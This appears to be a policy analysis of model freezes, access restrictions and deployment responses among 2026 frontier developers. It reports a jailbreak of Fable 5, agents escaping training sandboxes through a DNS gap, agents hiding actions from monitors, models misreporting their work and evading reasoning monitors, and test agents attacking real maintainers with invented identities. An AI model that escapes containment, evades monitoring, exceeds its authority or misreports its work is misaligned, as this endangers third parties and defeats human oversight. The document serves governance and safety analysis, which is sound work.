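Holding back a release protects the public against misuse, but it does little about unauthorized conduct by AI systems inside the company. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so they may behave worse than the versions customers get. A developer worried about this has to stop training or internal use. Neither step helps against a criminal who already has access to the released model, and no freeze can recall weights the developer has published.

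### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

The clearest freeze on existing access in 2026 began three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. After the release, researchers at Amazon found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government learned of the researchers' report.

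On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government requiring it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

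American users lost access too, though the order did not mention them, because it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Even a passport check at login might not have been enough. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that such controls can also cover indirect use, such as when a company's internal software passes a foreign employee's request to the model. The firm knew of no earlier case of the United States using export controls on a particular frontier model.

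### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), its wider worry was misuse by military or intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The administration had grounds for taking the warning seriously. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) says that companies besides Amazon had raised the alarm. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model behind safeguards that someone had just bypassed. Officials couldn't know within days how much further the method would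 go, and they could later reverse a suspension, unlike a successful attack on a power grid.

Anthropic objected to the evidence, the standard and the procedure. The demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws. When Anthropic later tested other models, the weaker Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model proof against every jailbreak, so recalling models over a narrow one would essentially halt new releases across the industry. On 12 June it had received only verbal evidence. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law.

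Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the Amazon report revealed little, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could have done with the same method, which is presumably what worried the government. Anthropic says that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the suspension probably prevented little misuse, though officials may have learned this only by testing while it was in place. The complaint about procedure is harder to answer, because a developer can't fix a problem efficiently if it has to guess what the problem is.

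### The return, and what "over 99%" covers

Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable. On 26 June the government approved access for a set of US organizations, which Bove puts at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The bypass mattered only for people whom Fable's safeguards were meant to stop, and these organizations already had permission to use the capabilities those safeguards block.

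Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 with the government's help. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only this technique, so another jailbreak could work every time without changing it. Anthropic adds that when the technique gets through, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

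The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan reports that Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

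### OpenAI's freezes

OpenAI's freezes were mostly its own decisions, and they mostly concerned training. The table gives the four main ones.

| What OpenAI froze | Trigger | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL training of its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks in summer 2026 | Harden and attack the research environments; extend monitoring |
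| Its largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra | The same | Until 28 August | Put new safety and security requirements in place |
| Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September | 11 days, until 1 October | Confirm that the gap was closed; do more attack tests |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety and alignment tests | Never released | Not applicable; GPT-6.2 Astra took its place on 17 November |

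Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then decided case by case which other work could resume. The two-week RL pause grew out of these restrictions. When OpenAI announced it on 18 August, many Astra workloads were still waiting to move into more secure environments, and safety research was due to move first.

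OpenAI used the time to isolate its workloads and build a new monitoring system. Before the incident, it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

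OpenAI kept the largest run paused longer while it tried out its safeguards on smaller ones. It restarted the largest run on 28 August but continued to hold back some small experimental runs.

### The September pause

About three weeks later, an agent in training got around the new protections. Its task was to identify the author of a blog post using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it looked for a way out of the training environment and found that the DNS server, which looks up internet addresses, could reach the public internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes how the agent sent questions through this server to an outside chatbot. After the chatbot correctly named the capital of France, the agent sent 18 more questions, most of them containing clues from the task.

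The monitoring did raise an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. So the summer's work had improved detection more than response. OpenAI's argument that the training was safe had also assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. With that assumption gone, OpenAI extended the pause to its other most capable models, and it decided never to resume training the model involved. (KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead links the pause in its headline to other incidents, but OpenAI's own report gives the DNS gap as the reason.)

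During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI says it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them. It repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, this time without internet access.

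The tests also uncovered a flaw that could let attackers run their own code through Brotli, a compression tool used in much web software. Brotli's developers had fixed the bug in February without realising it was dangerous, and had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the danger, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause in OpenAI's training therefore also helped protect a lot of software outside the company.

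The same article also reports that on 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

*OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model, which was due for release in October, had failed tests that included honesty. OpenAI, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorization or at telling users what work it had done. These are problems of unauthorized conduct, not misuse.

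OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1, the model it replaced. According to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. These comparisons with GPT-6 Astra don't show how much the new model improves on GPT-6.1. But it clearly still reported its own work poorly, which was one of the reasons OpenAI gave for holding back GPT-6.1.

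Capability meanwhile kept rising. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts on a set of recent flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened its default cybersecurity limits in response, and concedes that this hampers some legitimate research. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that reaches its High threshold for self-improvement, meaning help with developing AI systems. Before extending the model's internal use, OpenAI built Control Room, a central system that monitors the model's tasks and can stop them.

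### What a freeze buys

Most of a freeze's value comes from what people do with the time it gives them. Suppose a system causes an average of 0.01 serious incidents per week and will stay in use until a fixed date 50 weeks from now. A fix that halves the rate would take two weeks to build.

| What the developer does | Expected serious incidents over 50 weeks |
|---|---|
| Continues without a fix | 50 × 0.01 = 0.50 |
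| Freezes for two weeks, then restarts unchanged | 48 × 0.01 = 0.48 |
| Builds the fix while the system runs | 2 × 0.01 + 48 × 0.005 = 0.26 |
| Freezes while it builds the fix | 48 × 0.005 = 0.24 |

Here the fix accounts for nearly all of the reduction in expected incidents, and the freeze itself adds only 0.02. The freeze helps much more if the danger is unusually high during those two weeks. If a newly published, powerful jailbreak raised the rate to 0.2 incidents per week, the freeze would prevent 0.4 expected incidents. A freeze is also valuable if the fix would never get built with the system running.

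Both conditions seem to have applied to OpenAI in July. Its agents had already attacked another company, and its staff had to rebuild the clusters where the agents were running. An earlier repair, made without a long pause, had failed within days.

The case for the June suspension depends much more on whose account is right. If the bypass gave attackers as little as Anthropic says, the company could have kept Fable 5 online and sent more coding requests to Opus 4.8 while it trained its new classifier. If the bypass might have led to something worse, stopping access first was reasonable. Either way, the suspension gave the government a strong bargaining position. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. It might have agreed to much of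 this anyway, since it says it was building on nearly two years of cooperation.

### What a freeze costs

Freezing a model first hurts the people who rely on it. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them could fall back on Opus 4.8, which remained available, but switching isn't always simple for a business. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether their policies, customer contracts and validation procedures allowed a replacement. A company that had approved one coding assistant might have to choose between stopping work and using a model that its approval didn't cover. The law firm thought the disruption would matter particularly to companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model.

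Defenders also lose time. The US organizations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June had been without it for two weeks, and foreign partners waited longer. They could still look for flaws, but only with weaker models. Attackers using other models didn't have to stop. It is hard to know how many flaws went unfixed as a result.

A freeze imposed from outside can damage trust well beyond the company concerned. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own models. If many foreign customers drew the same conclusion, the United States would have less influence over the models they use.

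Delaying a release disrupts customers far less than withdrawing a product, because nobody depends on the model yet. An executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. That month, OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite what the company considered optimal.

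Freezing the system also hurts the developer. OpenAI says that its new security standards came with "great cost and delays to frontier research", and not all of its rivals paused when it did. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down.

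### Who decides when to restart?

These costs mount every day, so the pressure to restart grows even without new evidence. Both companies were also trying to attract investors. By the time of the June suspension, Anthropic had filed for a stock-market listing at a valuation of $965 billion, and Bove suggests that open hostility with the administration could have endangered the listing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. This doesn't prove that money decided the dates, but it is a good reason not to leave the decision to restart entirely to the company losing money.

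The June suspension had an outside judge but, at least at the start, no published condition for ending it. In September, OpenAI announced its conditions and then decided for itself that it had met them. Outsiders could fairly easily test one of them, whether the DNS gap was closed, but the other, additional attack testing, had no obvious end point. A firmer condition would set how long an independent team must try to escape without success, and let that team report the result. METR and Redwood might have filled this role, but three weeks after training resumed they still hadn't verified the repairs to the weaknesses they had found.

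### Promises to pause

A developer can also promise in advance to freeze, so that it doesn't have to decide under pressure. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company rolled back this commitment when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

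The old promise depended only on whether Anthropic could make its models safe. The new one also depends on how close its rivals are, and in 2026 they were close. Stopping for a few months does little harm to a developer with a large lead, so the revised policy keeps the promise only where it is easiest to keep. However, nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise once doing so became difficult, and its commitments on chemical and biological weapons still don't depend on its rivals.

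OpenAI has kept a broader but looser commitment to slow or stop work on systems it finds it cannot sufficiently safeguard, which leaves the judgement to OpenAI. It acted on this in 2026, and the pauses were real and had real downsides. But it paused training only after agents had got past their limits, and each of those pauses lasted weeks. Anthropic's reason for weakening its own promise was that the world may end up less safe if one developer pauses while others carry on with weaker protections.

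## What is the case for continuing without new limits?

Anthropic's worry about pausing alone can also justify continuing without new limits. Four other arguments support doing so: the capability is already available elsewhere, rivals will release it anyway, wide access helps defenders and researchers, and tests overstate the real harm. Most people who make one of these arguments want to keep some safeguards, but each argument weakens the case for adding a new one.

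### The capability is already available elsewhere

Anthropic argued this in June 2026, when it said that other public models could find the same flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5. Jaya Baloo of Aisle, a critic of restricted access, told Help Net Security that security chiefs should assume their adversaries already have capable models. If she is right, a new limit on one model would inconvenience its honest users but stop few attacks.

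The argument rests on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Suppose the yearly chance of a major cyberattack is 10% with the tools attackers have now, and 10.5% if a developer also releases its new model. The marginal risk is half a percentage point, and withholding the model would lower the chance of an attack by no more than that.

Marginal risk is a poor guide to how much danger is acceptable overall, because each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose the chance of an attack starts at 10%, and every developer accepts a release if it adds no more than one percentage point. If each new model adds half a point to the existing risk, six releases raise the chance to 13% without anyone breaking the rule. With the baseline fixed at 10%, the third release would have failed, because it would have brought the total increase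 to 1.5 points.

A fixed baseline has the opposite fault, because it can overstate what a developer prevents by withholding a model. Once an equally capable model is free to download, withholding another prevents very little, however dangerous the world has become. A developer therefore needs the moving baseline to judge what its own decision will change, and the fixed one to notice how far total risk has risen.

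OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses both a fixed baseline and one that changes with other companies' releases. Its High threshold for biology compares a model with what people could do in 2021, and its High threshold for AI self-improvement compares it with what they could do in 2024, so a rival's release doesn't raise either threshold. But when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. A rival's release can therefore reduce the safeguards OpenAI requires without changing the model's level.

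### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are the best test of availability, because their makers can't reliably screen requests or ban users. When AISI tested two leading Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks, the models' safeguards barely hindered the work. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but the testers overcame this by repeating the request a few times.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, collects the group's estimates, including one for general capability.

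| Source | Open-weight model | Type of test | Time behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The most capable at each point since January | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
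| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |

The last AISI row goes beyond the institute's headline range. On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best at hacking. AISI has fewer network results than short-task results, so it treats the network results as weaker evidence.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025, so the lag seems to have shortened. Epoch AI's October figure doesn't clearly continue that trend, though the two organisations use different tests. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. At list prices, one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the weaker DeepSeek model for the price of one with Claude.

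A lag of months can mean a large difference in ability, especially after a sudden jump. Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, they would reach its level between August and November, but AISI warns that its own results don't predict whether they will match that jump. In July, AISI and its US counterpart CAISI tested a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 did not run its own code using any of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, while the best closed models did so for about 20. It completed a simulated corporate attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' external safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have got those results from them.

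By late October the availability argument had become much stronger for one kind of attack. Mozilla publishes the code for some Firefox security fixes before shipping them to users. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A new limit on closed models would do little to stop an attacker who needs only exploits of this kind. It could still help a lot against attacks that no open-weight model can yet carry out, so a developer has to assess availability separately for each skill.

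### What can a restriction achieve in a few months?

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. Suppose a new model could find 1,000 flaws in a piece of software, and the software's maintainers use it to fix 15% of the remaining flaws each month. When an equally capable open-weight model arrives, 522 flaws will remain for attackers to find if the lag is four months, or 321 if it is seven. With no restriction, attackers could have started on all 1,000 immediately. If the maintainers fix only 2% a month, 868 flaws will remain even after seven months, and the restriction will have achieved much less.

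The fixes also have to reach users. The Firefox result suggests that attackers can learn where to look from a published fix, so a long delay before the update ships may use up some of the time the restriction gained. Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can repair them.

### Rivals will release it anyway

This argument is about a capability that others don't have yet but soon will. Anthropic accepted a version of it when it made its promise to pause depend on its lead over competitors. Events in April 2026 lend the argument some support. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed the same month and became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital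 Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But GPT-5.5 was also a closed model, so OpenAI could still limit what people did with it, and a rival model with such limits undermines a restriction much less than an unguarded release would.

The clause mentioned earlier in OpenAI's framework applies when a rival's model lacks comparable safeguards. It lets OpenAI relax its own safeguards if the company says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI must also first "rigorously confirm" that the rival's model has High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, and share information to show that its own protection is stronger.

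These conditions are weaker than they look. A rival that publishes its weights may have almost no lasting safeguards, so OpenAI could relax its own a long way and still be more protective. The condition on overall risk relies on a moving baseline, because the rival has already raised the risk by the time OpenAI measures its own contribution. The duty to announce the change is more useful, since outsiders can object. But OpenAI also considers rivals' models in its ordinary safeguard reviews, where the framework imposes no such duty. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it.

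OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but the latest public wording of the clause appears to be from April 2025. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of use. These requirements could make the clause matter less in practice, but they don't settle what OpenAI would do if a rival ignored them.

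The larger problem with the rivals argument is that it can be self-fulfilling. Suppose an unrestricted release by either of two developers would cause $10 billion of expected harm, and releases by both would cause $12 billion. A developer that expects its rival to release counts only $2 billion of additional harm from its own model, and may think the benefits to its customers outweigh that. If both reason this way, they cause $12 billion of expected harm that they could have avoided by both holding back. In September, OpenAI called for international standards to solve such collective action problems and said that discussions should cover both open and closed models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

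### Wide access helps defenders and researchers

Baloo thinks people who set access policies should ask whether a security tool's total benefit to defence outweighs the advantage it gives to offence. She thinks asking whether the tool could help an attacker is the wrong question, because almost any security tool could. She compares this with the US government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials weigh the benefits of disclosing a software flaw against those of keeping it secret.

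AISI makes a related case for open-weight models, though it also stresses their risks. An organisation can run one on its own machines without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research needs access to the weights, including some of AISI's own. Woodward and Rogoyski add that countries without a leading developer can use open-weight models to guard against losing access, as happened to many foreign users in June when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with the US directive.

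These are good reasons to give many people a capable model, but weaker reasons to give everyone every capability at once. Restricting access does hurt defenders somewhat, but more bug-finding tools don't help a project that already has more bug reports than it can handle. Baloo mentions that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, planned to take a month off from reviewing bug reports. She expects defenders to gain more than attackers over the next five years, but she thinks attackers have the momentum now. On that view, a short restriction while defenders catch up could make sense even if a permanent one would not.

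### Tests overstate the real harm

Woodward and Rogoyski support part of this argument but don't conclude that developers should continue without limits. In 2025, a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, but only a few attacks succeeded, and the attackers had to check its findings because it sometimes invented them. Woodward and Rogoyski say the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and that AI doesn't yet give attackers a way into well-maintained networks.

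They also suspect that some announcements about dangerous models are "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt" from companies that need to raise enormous sums. Simulated tests can also mislead, because AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Suspicion about marketing is a reason to discount a company's own claims, but government testers found large gains too. The record of past attacks also goes out of date quickly. In March 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that no public model could complete a realistic simulated attack on a company, and Mythos Preview completed one in AISI's tests the following month. An AI system that exploits only familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched computers, could still do great damage if it made attacks cheap enough, because so many organisations have those weaknesses.

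### What happened with the safeguards off

The most direct evidence against continuing without new limits comes from tests in which AISI removed some of the usual protections. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in July 2026 in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge inside simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work in conditions close to those of a human attacker.

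In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the simulation and took 19 actions against real people or organisations, by AISI's count. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

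These counts don't give a reliable rate of misconduct. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. Some runs had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it did not tell them how they could use the internet. Agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

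Independent evaluators have also tested GPT-6 Astra in simulation. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra tried to attack open-source maintainers and created fake identities, much as an agent had in AISI's July runs. Socket contrasts these findings with OpenAI's claim that Sol exceeded its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also found about half as many flags for serious misconduct with Astra in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

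Astra may behave differently in different situations. The simulated attacks harmed nobody, and a model that recognises a simulation may not behave as it would in a real company.

Ordinary users work under different conditions. Their models have classifiers, developers look for misuse afterwards, and users rarely set a nearly impossible hacking task. The tests therefore don't show that one in twelve everyday sessions will end in an attack on strangers. They are more relevant to developers' own research and to vetted security teams, who may use models without some of the usual filters. They also undermine the claim that existing safeguards make new ones unnecessary, because a developer that relies on its classifiers needs to know what the model might do when they fail.

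### Deciding to continue and failing to reconsider

Continuing on the existing terms can be a reasonable decision if someone has reviewed the new evidence. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group can review test results, conclude that the model falls below every threshold, and recommend no further action. Users would see the same result without a review, but a review should leave a record of the evidence and reasoning that others can challenge when the facts change.

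An AI system may continue without new limits simply because nobody reconsiders its access. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". AISI's job is to measure those advances, so a company with less expertise could easily make the same mistake.

Some policies deliberately default to adding no new limits. Under OpenAI's framework, a model derived from one below the High threshold, for example by fine-tuning or distillation, ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. This avoids a lot of repeated testing, but it works only if someone notices the signs of such an increase.

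Scheduled reviews help catch changes that would otherwise go unnoticed. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models, and sooner if further training or new integrations change the risk. But if cybersecurity capabilities double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, they grow about 2.4-fold between reviews six months apart.

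Customers can also continue without new limits by default. If the company with the coding assistant has set its software to adopt each new model automatically, it would get the exploit-writing model without anyone there deciding to accept it. AISI now requires a positive reason for giving an evaluation internet access. The company could similarly keep the old model until someone has tried the new one and approved it.

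## Which response fits which kind of excess capability?

Once a developer has reviewed the evidence and decided to act, it needs a response that suits the danger. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, gave developers a graded set of responses, so that they could deal with a problem in a released model without always having to withdraw it. They sorted the options into five groups:

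- restrictions on users, such as blocking some accounts or admitting only an approved list
- limits on frequency, such as a maximum number of prompts per hour
- restrictions on capabilities or features, such as filtering answers, removing a skill or limiting how far the model can act alone
- restrictions on uses, such as banning high-stakes applications or cutting off tools
- shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it

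The list draws heavily on a 2023 paper by Shevlane and others, and the procedure for using it comes from US government guidance on computer security incidents. O'Brien, Ee and Williams combined the two into a plan for AI models already in use. AI companies had used some of the tools before. OpenAI, for example, had blocked users in Italy.

### Four stages of a response

In one of their invented scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts that customers can send per hour. Agents built on the model used to stop after a few minutes of each hour, and now they can keep working. Journalists then discover that a group is using such agents to destabilize a small country's government. The response has four stages:

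1. **Preparation.** Before anything goes wrong, the company decides what evidence will trigger which response and who can order it. It also agrees on backup systems with customers such as emergency services.
2. **Monitoring.** The security team watches usage data, test results and the news. Here, the news reports raise the alarm.
3. **Response.** The company restores the old hourly limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, and informs the authorities.
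4. **Recovery.** The company identifies the attackers, adds further restrictions and tracking, and lifts the hourly limit several months later.

The third stage includes containment, which stops the harm from spreading, and remediation, which fixes the cause. Blocking an account may contain an attack, but it can't recall a virus design the user has already shared.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommend a low threshold for gentle responses, such as filtering, and a high one for shutdown, because a shutdown can break products customers have built on the model. They also want an extremely high bar for bringing back a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe.

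Much of this is now common practice. Anthropic filters requests, falls back on older models and keeps a list of approved users. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has four levels of safeguards, with higher levels for more capable models, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Companies that sign the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, as necessary, if its risks are unacceptable.

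Companies seem underprepared. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still calls for tested plans for when to freeze fine-tuning, cut off access or return to an earlier version. A clearer plan could have helped OpenAI's staff in September, when they were unsure whether a training run should have stopped automatically.

### Comparing the responses

The table splits narrowing in two because removing a skill works very differently from removing a permission. The speeds are rough estimates for cases where the developer still controls the model.

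| Response | What it stops | What it leaves open | Speed | Reversibility | Cost to legitimate users | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | All use of whatever the developer switches off | Published or stolen weights; other models | Hours | Easy, unless a government has to agree | Highest, because everyone loses the system | Enforcement |
| Narrowing the model | Use of the removed skill | Further training that restores it; skills too useful to remove | Slow if the removal has to last | Easy if the developer keeps the original | Some loss in related subjects | Tests that show the skill has gone |
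| Narrowing authority | Actions beyond the remaining permissions | Harmful advice; escapes from the sandbox | Minutes to hours | Easy | Some tasks fail or take longer | Enforcement |
| Partitioning | Use by people outside the vetted group | Insiders; stolen accounts; misconduct by agents | Days to weeks, for vetting | Easy if the split is a policy, slow if it is in the weights | High for those who can't qualify | Identity checks, plus classifiers for everyone else |
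| Interface routing | Most restricted requests or actions | Jailbreaks; harmful projects split into innocent requests | Hours with an existing classifier, weeks with a new one | Easy | Weaker answers or delays after false alarms | Classifiers for requests, enforcement for actions |
| Unrestricted continuation | Nothing new | The whole excess capability | Immediate | The developer can add limits later but can't undo harm | None at first | Existing safeguards |

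Partitioning by policy and routing both leave the skill in the model, so anyone who gets past the safeguards gets all of it.

### Dangerous advice to the public

When the danger is what a model tells people, routing is usually the best main response, with a partition for professionals who need the restricted answers. Limiting the model's authority does little, because the user can still act on the advice.

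In an example from O'Brien, Ee and Williams, someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen, and the developer moves everyone except safety-critical customers to the previous model until it fixes the problem. Anthropic's fallback is more precise because it can switch a single request, so a user asking about tax law keeps the stronger model. But this works only if the developer can recognise the dangerous requests. In the first hours after someone publishes a new jailbreak, moving everyone to the older model may be safer.

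Frequency limits work well against harms that grow with volume, such as mass phishing. They are much less useful against weapons development, where one good answer may be enough to enable harm.

A partition alone would leave out too many defenders. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), said that giving a capability to 200 organizations barely helps the industry, whereas general access would let defenders work as fast as attackers. Project Glasswing had about that many organizations at the time. Fable's routing gives the public most of the model's other skills but still withholds some that defenders would want.

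### An agent that exceeds its instructions

An agent that acts outside its instructions should lose authority quickly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends isolating a possibly compromised agent. The operator revokes its credentials, blocks its outgoing traffic, freezes its task queue and takes a snapshot of its sandbox. The operator also preserves logs and memory so that investigators can find out what went wrong. The same steps make sense if the agent misbehaves without an attacker.

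Vetting users doesn't help when the model itself is causing the problem. In another scenario from O'Brien, Ee and Williams, a user asks a model to develop an antiviral drug, and the model hijacks requests meant for other copies of itself to get more computing power. An automatic rule cuts off everyone except approved essential users, but about 15% of the answers those users get are still unrelated to their requests. The head of the security team then shuts the model down without waking the chief executive, because the company's plan allows it. The shutdown would have taken longer if the company hadn't delegated this power in advance.

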